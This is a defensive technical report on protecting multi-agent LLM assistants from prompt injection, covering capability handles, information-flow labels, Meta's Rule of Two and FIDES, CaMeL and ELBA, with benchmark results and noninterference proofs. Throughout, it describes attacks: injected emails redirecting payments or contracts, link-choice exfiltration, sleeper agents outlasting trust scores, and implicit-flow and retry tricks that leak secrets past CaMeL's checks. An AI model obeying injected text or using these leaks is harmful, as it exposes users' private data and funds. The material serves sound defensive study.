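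To revoke an agent's access during an attack, a responder has to both end the task and cancel the agent's tokens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that cancelling the token does not stop work already under way. No form of revocation recovers data that the agent has already sent out. The guide recommends narrow, short-lived credentials, which also limit the damage if nobody remembers to revoke them. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) goes further by limiting a capability to one exact action. The code uses up the capability before the action runs, so injected text cannot cause a second payment by making the agent retry.

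Handles created on demand also make a system harder to inspect. In Alhindi's design, a file fixes every capability before the system starts, so an auditor can read in advance everything the agents could ever call. The planner there could not create a new handle for Ruth's question. seL4 allows programs to create and revoke capabilities while running, but then the auditor no longer has a complete list.

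### What a capability leaves open

Alhindi measured the benefit on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, using a small model, GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 48 per cent of cases when the agent held capabilities for every function, and in 7 per cent when it held only those its task required. In the restricted case, the model still saw the full list of functions and attempted 2,095 calls that the kernel refused. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 68 to 58 per cent, which is not a statistically significant drop with only 37 tasks. These are best-case figures, because Alhindi took each task's list of functions from the benchmark's solution. A developer who has to guess beforehand what Ruth will ask for would grant more capabilities.

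Every attack that got through used only functions that the task required. In about half, the agent needed to send money to pay a bill, and it sent money to the attacker. A capability restricted to one payee would have prevented this, but the payee's account number is often in the bill, which the agent has to read first.

Capabilities limit what a component can call, while labels limit where data goes afterwards. In the banking case, a label would have recorded that the account number came from an untrusted document.

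The same gap exists for secrets, as Lampson (1973) explained in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs a service, a program that somebody else wrote, on private data. Even if access control works perfectly and the service can read only what the customer has given it, it can still leak that data. The service might remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or encode a few bits in the customer's bill. It could also vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program detects. Lampson adds that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence, but a leak usually leaves none.

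Confinement is Lampson's term for preventing this. Capabilities help, since a program without a capability for any file cannot write one. But most useful services have to return something or call something, and a capability for an outgoing channel does not restrict what the holder sends through it. Lampson's rules for confinement are therefore strict. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, which would bar the mail-reading model from the shared notes store. Any untrusted program it calls must also be confined. Finally, the caller must determine everything the program sends through its remaining channels, which Lampson calls masking. For the web-research agent, this would mean the planner had to choose every address in advance.

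"Capability" has a second meaning in this field. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading, takes its name from "capabilities for machine learning". The programmer Simon Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that its capabilities are tags on variables that record where a value came from and who may read it. In this report's terms, these tags are labels, and holding a labelled value does not give a component the right to call anything.

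### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Many developers will build neither handles nor labels, but they can still follow two rules of thumb that only require listing what an agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this warning by recommending that an agent have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's, since it also covers actions such as deleting a file or moving a meeting.

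Willison considers the route out the easiest of the three to remove. Two incidents in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the collected posts on his weblog, suggest that removing it completely is still hard. Anthropic's Claude had a tool that could open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, a restriction close to Lampson's masking, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher used this exception to make Claude spell out a user's name through its choice of links. Anthropic has since removed the exception. Six months earlier, another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, had restricted traffic to approved domains. These included Anthropic's own, and an injected instruction could get files uploaded there to the attacker's account. Ruth's two-site handle has the same weakness if either site lets visitors store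 data that others can collect.

According to Meta, an agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. That is weak protection if people approve nearly everything. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. An automated reviewer would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands, though Willison points out that the other 11 per cent would still have got through.

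Some pairs of properties can also be harmful. Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. The attack on OpenAI's vending-machine agent is an example, unless the machine's prices count as a sensitive system. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection and does not consider it sufficient by itself.

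A bigger problem for systems of several models is that developers apply both rules to one agent at a time. Ruth's assistant passes when each agent is checked separately. The planner has private data and can send mail, but never opens a message or web page itself. The mail-reading model reads strangers' text and private mail, but cannot send anything. The web-research agent reads untrusted pages and contacts websites, but has no private data. The contract still reached the stranger because the mail-reading model passed the stranger's instruction to the planner in its summary.

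Alhindi extends the Rule of Two to a whole team. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can send text to the second, directly or through a shared store. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along the arrows, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both sets can change state or send something out. If all agents can message one another, both sets contain the whole team as soon as one agent reads untrusted text and one reads private data, so splitting the three powers among different agents does not help the team satisfy the rule.

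Alhindi tried the check on a team of five agents that paid a firm's invoices. All five kept the rule individually, but four broke it once the check included the messages and a shared ledger. In a live test, an email from a supplier's address asked any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the agent changed the account. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a small parser that returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. After that, the request reached no agent in 40 runs. But the repaired team passes the check partly by definition, because the check counts the parser's output as clean. A sender still chooses the total on an invoice, and the approving agent could approve a false total.

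Prohibiting certain combinations of actions, as Muruaga does, is another way to catch powers that recombine. The code records which types of action have occurred in a session and blocks, for instance, an external message after a confidential file has been read. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls, this blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one pair from the list of prohibited combinations let 39.9 per cent of them through. The record is also lost when the session ends, so an agent could save a secret in the notes store on Monday and send it on Tuesday. Labels that stay with the note would prevent this. They would also permit an external message unrelated to the confidential file, as long as the planner has not read the file.

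### Grants that follow a trust score

A system might also base an agent's capabilities on its past conduct. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent five scores, for qualities such as factual reliability and cooperative behaviour. Each score is T = a/(a + b), where a summarises the checks that the agent has passed and b those that it has failed. At each update, the code multiplies a and b by a forgetting factor γ, then adds 1 to a for a success or a penalty ω to b for a failure. Access depends on a combined score, which is determined mostly by the weakest of the five, and the code revokes a capability when the combined score falls below that capability's threshold.

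The method is meant to counter "sleeper" agents, which cooperate until they have gained trust and then misbehave. In a simulation with γ = 0.985, ω = 3 and a threshold of 0.55, an agent stayed agreeable while its factual reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.3. It lost its capability after 3.1 steps on average. The simulation drew the check results at random and used no language model. It also assumed that each quality has an informative check, which is the difficult part in practice.

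A patient attacker could do better than the simulated one. Before it turned malicious, the simulated agent failed about one check in ten, which by the formula keeps its score near 0.75. After a long flawless record, a is close to 1/(1 − 0.985), or about 67, and b is close to zero. With the same parameters, the score is still 0.57 after fifteen failures in a row and drops below the threshold only at the sixteenth. If the other four scores are perfect, the combined score is no lower. A deployer could set a stricter threshold, but an agent needs only one email to steal a contract, and its score is highest just before its first failure.

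Prompt injection does not require a disloyal agent. The mail-reading model may have summarised ten thousand messages faithfully before the stranger's email arrives, but that record gives no information about the new email. Santos-Grueiro instead bases each grant on provenance, meaning the sources that influenced the particular request. This is meant to prevent what Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up authorising an action. An error log may be used to identify the file that needs repair, but not to choose the tool or mark the repair as approved. Under such a rule, the stranger's email could supply a proposed meeting time but not the recipient of a contract, however good the model's record was.

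If the first provenance label is wrong, every later check relies on the error. Provenance also doesn't show when a component has become unreliable, which a score might detect. It is therefore safer to use a score to take capabilities away from a failing component, and never to grant one that the request's provenance would not justify.

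## Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

Once a planner has read a stranger's email, everything it writes carries the email's label. The plain tracking loop then blocks most consequential actions for the rest of the conversation, including those Ruth asked for. Developers can avoid this by having the planner work with the email without reading it.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but reads only trusted text. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between the two.

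1. The privileged model requests the latest email and asks the controller to store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches and stores the email, but does not show it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display a short introduction followed by VAR2. The controller fills in the summary on Ruth's screen.

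The privileged model is the planner, and it has handled the email without reading it. In the attack on Ruth, the planner read the mail-reading model's summary, which Willison's pattern forbids. A malicious prompt can make a model repeat the injection in its output, so Willison treats the quarantined model's output as no safer than its input. The one exception is an answer from a fixed list of categories, which the controller can check against the list before passing it on.

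Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" in the same post. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't protect a user who trusts what the assistant displays. A summary could tell Ruth to paste a block of encoded text into a website, and the block could contain her private mail.

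### Planning with names instead of contents

Costa and colleagues built the idea into the ordinary loop of model queries and tool calls. When a tool returns a result, the code stores it under a new name, such as `email_1`, and adds only the name to the conversation. The planner can write that name wherever a tool expects an argument, and the code replaces it with the stored result just before running the tool. The code can also restrict the planner's output so that the planner can only write names that exist.

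A tool call and its arguments can now have different labels. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its choice of tool and recipient is trusted, while the body of the message has the label of `email_1`. A policy for the mail tool can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted body. Under such a policy, the planner can deal with Ruth's question about product recalls by having the code mail `report_1`, the web-research agent's report, to Daniel, although the report may still be false.

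Hiding every result would deprive the planner of harmless information that it could use. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, therefore compares the label of each part of a result with the context label, and hides the part only if showing it would raise the context label:

hide a part with label ℓ if ℓ ⋢ ℓ_context

In a fresh conversation, Ruth's planner might see each email's sender and arrival time, with variable names in place of the subject and body. The same rule can hide confidential data. If the contract remains in a variable, the planner can have it mailed to Daniel and still run a public web search afterwards. FIDES shows the planner untrusted text if the context is already untrusted, because hiding it would gain nothing. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data only to protect integrity and relied on the policy checks for confidentiality.

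The planner can use hidden text in two ways. It can have the code expand a variable, which puts the contents into the planner's context and raises the context label accordingly. Or it can send a question and the relevant variables to a quarantined model. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of the variables used.

Variables hide the contents of data from the planner, but not everything about the data. In one test, a user asked the planner to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner saw variables in place of the channel names and messages, but it could still count the messages, and it picked the channel whose list came back empty. No injected instruction could have reached the planner this way. But anyone who can post in a channel can change its message count, so untrusted people still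 had some influence over which channel Alice was added to.

### Requests with a fixed plan and requests without one

How well this works depends on how much the planner has to know. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the mailbox, files and web pages contain. Let D be the set of possible states of the stored data, and S(d) the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if

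⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Here a variable counts as the same argument whatever it contains. A task is data-dependent if no single sequence works for every state, so the planner must learn something about the data before it can choose its next step. Three requests, adapted from Costa and colleagues' examples, show the difference.

Ruth first asks the assistant to forward her three latest emails to Mei. An ordinary planner reads the emails and then requests the message to Mei. Since it makes that request after reading strangers' text, the trusted-context policy blocks it. A planner with variables makes the same two calls without reading anything:

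```
emails_1 = read_mail(3)
send_mail(to="Mei", body=emails_1)
```

The request to send now depends only on Ruth's words. An injected instruction in one of the emails still reaches Mei's inbox, where her own assistant may read it. If the mail tool requires both a trusted context and a recipient who is permitted to read the content, the code must get Ruth's approval before sending, because the senders did not address their emails to Mei.

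Next, Ruth wants Mei to have a summary instead. The planner cannot write one without reading the emails, and if it expands the variable, its context becomes untrusted and the code blocks the message. The quarantined model can do the reading:

```
emails_1  = read_mail(3)
summary_1 = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails_1)
send_mail(to="Mei", body=summary_1)
```

The task is still data-independent, because these three calls are right for any mailbox. A stranger's email cannot redirect the message, but it can spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty, an example from Costa and colleagues. Since one model reads all three emails together, the stranger can also distort what Mei learns about the other two. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a remedy called the map-reduce pattern, from a paper by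 researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. A separate model processes each document and the system combines the results, so a malicious document can corrupt only its own entry.

Finally, Ruth asks the assistant to look through the three emails and create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting. This task is data-dependent because the emails determine whether the planner should call the calendar tool. With FIDES, the planner can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and expand only that answer. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into `details_1`, then passes `details_1` to the calendar tool.

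The planner has then read one bit of untrusted data, so a strict policy would still block the calendar call. Costa and colleagues propose accepting such small answers, and a later section covers this relaxation along with other ways of lowering labels. Even when the system works as intended, a stranger can put a meeting in Ruth's calendar by asking for one, because her request allows it.

### A plan written as a program

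CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, goes further and has the planner write the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. Willison explains that the planner writes in a restricted form of Python, since language models already write Python well, and that a purpose-built interpreter executes the program. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to send Daniel the document he wanted at their last meeting, and says that the notes give both its title and his address. The plan might be:

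```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Daniel")
title   = ask_quarantined("Which document did Daniel want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Daniel's email address?", notes)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=fetch_document(title))
```

A similar example in the CaMeL paper revealed a flaw in the dual-model pattern that Willison says he had not known about. Suppose the notes contain text from a stranger. The planner never reads it, but the quarantined model does, and an injected instruction can make that model return the stranger's address. The plan then runs exactly as written and sends the document to the stranger.

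CaMeL's interpreter tracks which variables derive from which others, including that `address` came from `notes`. A policy on the mail tool can then require a known recipient. If the address is unknown, the code can ask Ruth. A better plan would avoid the question by taking Daniel's address from the firm's own directory. The design-patterns paper that Willison summarises describes a simple version of this, called plan-then-execute. An agent asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss fixes the boss's address before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry can then corrupt the text of the email but not change who receives it.

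A CaMeL program can contain conditions, so the meeting request becomes an "if" around the calendar call, but the planner has to write every branch in advance. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the tasks that designs of this kind cannot handle are those in which the untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. "Do whatever is on Helga's checklist" is one such request. FIDES would let the planner open the checklist, but the policy would then block most of the actions on it.

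Planners sometimes get around this limit, which removes the protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on a banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The planner had written the program before reading any data, as the design requires, yet the file could trigger any tool. With policy checks switched off, injected text succeeded in two runs of this task. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the protection holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of the program's flow. Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the way CaMeL tracks labels, which the next section covers.

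### Tests on AgentDojo

Most evidence about these designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated environments: office work, travel, banking and Slack. An injection task is a goal that an attacker might have, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants text meant to achieve this goal in data the agent will read while working for the user, and then checks which goals the agent achieved. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. In writing the attack texts, they assumed that the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

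With GPT-4o as the planner, FIDES without policy checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 21. The remaining attacks succeeded because the planner could still expand an untrusted variable and follow the instructions in it. With policy checks, FIDES stopped all of them. A simpler planner that could pass variables to tools but never expand them also had no genuine successes, even without policy checks. Hiding data is therefore enough to stop these attacks if the planner can never expand variables, but a planner that can expand them also needs policy checks.

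The table gives the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In banking, FIDES regained about a quarter of what the ordinary planner lost to the checks. Much of the remaining loss is deliberate. Costa and colleagues classified 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes. It confused variable names, and in one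 Slack task it made its context untrusted by fetching a list of channels that it did not need.

The exception is travel, where the ordinary planner did far better than FIDES under the same checks. Hiding data helps only when the policy would restrict the planner for having seen it. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not lower the ordinary planner's score. FIDES still hid the data behind variables, which GPT-4o handled badly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled them better and completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with FIDES, against 75 per cent with the ordinary planner.

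The scores for the variables-only planner overstate its ability. The researchers classified every travel task as unsolvable without reading untrusted text, yet this planner completed 44 per cent of them. It guessed some answers, recommending the right hotel without having seen any ratings and, in a banking task about a New Year's gift, picking the only transaction dated 1 January. With o1, the same planner completed 4 per cent of the travel tasks, much closer to the zero that the classification implies.

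None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but the trusted-context policy used in these tests would not stop every attack. It checked only the label on the call itself, although FIDES can label each argument separately. If Ruth asked the assistant to pay a bill, the policy would let it send the money to an account number that a quarantined model had copied from a forged bill.

Garby and colleagues estimated how many attacks fall into this gap. AgentDojo's banking environment has 144 pairs of a user task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the calls in the plan could serve the attacker, as when the user wants to pay somebody and the attacker wants to receive the payment. Reliably stopping those attacks requires checking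 the arguments' labels. However, the benchmark hardly tests this difference. Even with its policy checks switched off, CaMeL withstood the attack in 279 of the 282 completed runs on those 47 pairs.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind FIDES, repeated the AgentDojo tests with later models, up to GPT-5. They counted the tasks that each planner completed without violating a policy, and so without needing human approval. With GPT-5, the ordinary planner with checks completed 43.4 per cent and FIDES 57.1 per cent. The undefended planner completed 72.3 per cent, assuming a person approved everything it did. The figures for GPT-4o were 38.4, 50.3 and 72.2 per cent. Moving from GPT-4o to the far more capable GPT-5 thus raised FIDES's completion rate by only about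 seven points.

Giving the planner the rules in advance helped more. In FIDES, the planner encounters a policy only when the code blocks a call. Prudentia, an extension by Kolluri and colleagues, includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and keeps the planner updated on its own context label. It also instructs the planner to explain, before expanding a variable, why it needs to and which calls it plans to make next. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without approval, matching the undefended planner.

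The same additions reduced GPT-4o's score from 50.3 to 42.5 per cent, so they seem to need a model that can follow fairly involved instructions. They also cost more. The average banking task with GPT-4o cost about 0.4 US cents with the ordinary planner, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia, although the researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

Hiding data from the planner can even help an agent complete more tasks while it is under attack. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit while the agent tries to comment on a post or vote for it. On GitLab, o1 completed 62.5 per cent of its tasks as an ordinary planner and 85.4 per cent with Prudentia, because the planted text no longer reached the planner. These tasks are the easiest case for hiding data in variables, though, since an agent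 can comment or vote without knowing what the post says.

CaMeL has gained less from newer models. Garby and colleagues ran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. Without policy checks, it completed 66.7 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 70.8 per cent with MiMo-v2.5, but the checks reduced both figures to 37.5 per cent. The margins of error exceed 20 percentage points because the tasks are so few, but the large drop with both models suggests that the policies rather than the models are now the main limit.

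### Sub-agents that keep their tools

A quarantined model without tools suits the mail-reading job, which only requires reading, but not web research. Ruth's web-research agent has to open a page, pick a promising link and follow it. If it had no tools, the planner would have to choose every page without having read the previous one.

Zhou and colleagues use labels to restrict such an agent without taking away its tools. In their approach, language-based agent control, agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, a programming language whose types record what effects a program can have. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses an operation outside the permitted set. Their implementation, ELBA, uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, to track labels.

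In ELBA, the planner handles untrusted material by starting a sub-agent in an enclosed computation with its own context label. The sub-agent can read a web page and then call tools, but each tool first compares its requirements with the sub-agent's label, which has fallen to the level of the page. The result returns to the planner as a sealed value, much like a FIDES variable, and leaves the planner's own label unchanged. For example, a sub-agent might read several websites and draft a message to Daniel. The planner then passes the sealed draft to the messaging tool, which checks the recipient and the contents. Unlike a CaMeL planner, ELBA agents can read some data, act, and then decide what to read next.

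Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. With policies enforced, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because its agents query the model again as new data comes in.

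The advantage under policies is less certain than a doubling suggests. An earlier version of the Haskell system, whose results Garby and colleagues cite, completed 8 tasks, while CaMeL completed 7. ELBA also enforces a policy the researchers designed themselves, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of policy. Both systems complete far fewer tasks when policies apply, however they organise their agents.

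None of the benchmark's 105 Slack attacks succeeded against either system with any of the four models, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated compromised sub-agents. Whenever a sub-agent in ELBA received data containing an injection, they deleted its real task and gave it only the attacker's text. Without policies, between 114 and 310 of 735 such attacks succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded with policies. This is better evidence for the label checks than the ordinary benchmark, because the result does not depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack. However, the policies also reduced the number of user tasks completed during these attacks, from between 494 and 558 to between 294 and 351.

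A sub-agent with tools depends more heavily on correct labels. If a developer wrongly labels a web page as trusted, a quarantined model that reads the page still cannot call anything, whereas a sub-agent in ELBA can use every tool that accepts trusted data. Garby and colleagues similarly point out that when agents act on data as they read it, separation alone no longer stops two-thirds of the benchmark's banking attacks, and every defence depends on enforcement. Ruth's mail-reading model should therefore stay without tools, since it needs none. Her web-research agent does need them, but the narrow handle described earlier, which covers two sites for twenty minutes, limits what it can do if a label is wrong.

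## What a proof of secure information flow covers

Label checks protect Ruth only if the code that tracks and compares the labels is correct. Benchmark results are weak evidence of that, since CaMeL withstood nearly all of AgentDojo's banking attacks even with its policy checks switched off. A proof can cover every possible email, but only for a stated property of the system as the researchers described it. Its value therefore depends on which property they chose and what their description left out.

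### Noninterference

The standard property comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They considered users who share a machine. A group G does not interfere with a user u if nothing that G does affects what u can see. Let w be any sequence of commands, and out_u(w) what the machine shows u after executing it. Now delete every command that came from G, and call the remaining sequence purge_G(w). Noninterference requires

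out_u(w) = out_u(purge_G(w)) for every w

The name "purge" comes from a later formulation in Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992). Nobody could check every sequence, so Rushby reduces the proof to conditions on single steps. Roughly, states that look alike to u must give u the same outputs and still look alike after any step taken from both, and no step by G may change what u sees.

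For programs and agents, researchers usually define secure information flow by comparing two runs on different data. For confidentiality, two runs whose data differ only in their secrets must produce the same public outputs. For integrity, two runs whose data differ only in their untrusted parts must produce the same trusted outputs. In an assistant with the integrity property, no rewording of the stranger's email could change any output labelled as trusted, such as the recipient of the contract. A log of one run cannot establish either property, because it does not show what would have happened with other data.

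The formulation that deletes commands tests whether u can tell that somebody acted at all, while the one that changes the data tests only whether u can learn its contents. If a supplier must not find out that Ruth has consulted the legal department, a proof that protects only the contents of Daniel's documents is not enough. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues examined eleven formally verified systems, including operating-system kernels and a file system, and found four categories of specification, all called noninterference.

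### A harmless message that reveals a balance

Costa and colleagues guarantee something weaker for their planning loop, called explicit secrecy. Take one run and hold its sequence of tool calls fixed. That sequence defines a function g, which turns the stored data at the start into the stored data at the end. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means that two states agree on all public data. Because g is fixed, the definition ignores anything an observer learns from which sequence of calls the run took.

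Suppose the assistant can see the firm's bank balance and sends Helga the message "Our office is closed on Friday" only if the balance is above €50,000. This violates noninterference, because the secret balance affects what an outsider sees. Explicit secrecy still holds, because in the run that sends the message, g adds the same sentence to the outgoing mail whatever the balance is, and in the run that does not, g adds nothing.

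If Helga knows the rule, she has learned one bit about the balance. This is an implicit flow, because she learns it from the choice of action and not from the data in the message. Twenty such messages, each sent or withheld according to a different threshold, could reveal any balance below about a million euros to the nearest euro.

FIDES would block this if the planner wrote the sentence after reading the balance, because the sentence would then carry the balance's label. But if the notice came from a public web page and was still in a variable, it would keep its public label, and a check on the message body alone would let it through.

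Costa and colleagues accept such flows because they consider noninterference too restrictive. It would essentially forbid any tool call that may write public data after any call that may read secrets. Once the assistant had opened the contract, it could no longer search the web or write to an outsider. They point out that TaintDroid, which tracks data on Android phones, makes the same compromise. They argue that explicit secrecy stops most practical injections when combined with safety rules, which forbid particular actions or sequences of actions.

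Garby and colleagues reply that a deliberate gap in tracking is hard to audit, because when a value gets through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was a harmless exception or a leak. They add that explicit secrecy is weakest for programs that can easily turn data into decisions, such as agents that write and run code. The FIDES theorem also covers only one fixed loop and treats the model as deterministic.

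The objection that noninterference is too restrictive is convincing for an assistant with a single conversation, where one secret affects everything that follows. It is weaker if the assistant can read the secret in a separate conversation. Some requests remain difficult either way. If Ruth wants Helga to hear "go ahead" only when there is enough money, the message must reveal something about the balance. Noninterference forbids the message until somebody authorises an exception, whereas explicit secrecy can allow it without anybody's authorisation.

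### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL does try to track implicit flows. If a program sends mail inside a branch that depends on the balance, the interpreter treats the call as secret and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found two ways around this. The first works like the following program:

```
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 50000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_mail(to="stranger", body="Hello")
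```

With a balance of €80,000, the program sets `flag` to false inside a secret branch, so CaMeL labels `flag` secret. The next branch then does not run, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and CaMeL sends the email. With €20,000, `flag` stays true and public, the second branch sets `rich` to false, and no email is sent. In this trick, known since 1974, the value of `rich` always matches the secret, but the assignment that should raise its label does not run when the email is sent.

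The usual fix is to stop a program when it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch, here at `flag = False`. The tutorial *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) proves that programs that finish under a monitor with restrictions on secret branches don't leak secrets into public values. Stopping the program still reveals one bit about the balance, since the program would have continued if the balance were lower.

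CaMeL's other leak can reveal many such bits instead of one. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the monitor starts another attempt with the labels reset. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. One attempt could test whether the balance is above €500,000, and the next could test €250,000 or €750,000, depending on the result. Repeating this reveals the whole balance. CaMeL censors the error messages it carries between attempts, but has no formal guarantee that this stops the leak.

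Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text made the system treat the result as trusted. Tracking often fails at the boundary of the component that does it, and CaMeL has no theorem that would have exposed the gaps. The researchers don't attribute such flaws to careless programming.

### A language for conversations

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which agents are ordinary programs. One operation sends a prompt to the model and returns its answer. `fork` runs part of a program in a copy of the current conversation and afterwards restores the original, and `clear` empties the current conversation. A developer can build a quarantined model from these operations:

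```
quarantine(prompt) = fork (clear; ask(prompt))
```

To find a meeting time in a stranger's email, the assistant forks Ruth's conversation, clears the copy and puts the email into it, which makes the copy untrusted. When the fork ends, the assistant discards the copy and returns to Ruth's conversation, which is still trusted. It keeps only the answer, which it labels untrusted. If the assistant didn't clear the copy, the model reading the email would also see everything Ruth had said.

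Every value and every conversation has a label. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which records what influenced the decision to reach it. If the model returns code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so code from a poisoned conversation can produce only untrusted results. Tools contain assertions that stop the run if an argument's label breaks the policy. The rule that stops the first CaMeL leak also applies to conversations, so a program cannot add a message to a public conversation from inside a secret branch.

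### Noninterference when answers are random

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a theorem about agents has to compare probabilities. For a given input, an LLMbda program produces each possible final result with some probability. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never reaches a final result, for instance because an assertion stopped it.

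Strict noninterference would require equal probabilities for any two inputs that look alike to the observer. LLMbda satisfies a termination-insensitive version, which lets a secret influence whether a program finishes but nothing else. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results, as the observer sees them, for the two inputs. There must be a third set of probabilities ω such that

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, and ω adds up to at most 1

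Suppose that the assistant sends Helga one of two replies. The table compares a high balance with two possible behaviours for a low one.

| Result | High balance | Low balance, allowed | Low balance, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reply B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Program stops early | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first behaviour is allowed because ω can be 0.5 for each reply. In the forbidden case, ω would have to be at least 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, which adds up to 1.1, more than 1. The definition also limits the leak, because the statistical distance between the two columns (half the sum of the absolute differences between the replies' probabilities) can be at most the average probability of stopping early. That average is 0.05 in the allowed case. If a program always finishes, the probabilities must be identical in both columns.

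Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, but this was wrong. In the allowed case, it would compare 0.5 with 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and so reject a difference that exists only because some runs stop. They took the right definition from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022).

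The proof obtains ω using an altered version of the language. As soon as part of the computation becomes secret to the observer, the altered version skips that part and substitutes an empty value. It therefore behaves the same for both inputs and produces every observable result at least as often as the original.

The theorem holds for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model. The proof assistant Lean has checked it, and the Lean theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the model. The researchers believe no earlier agent software had this property.

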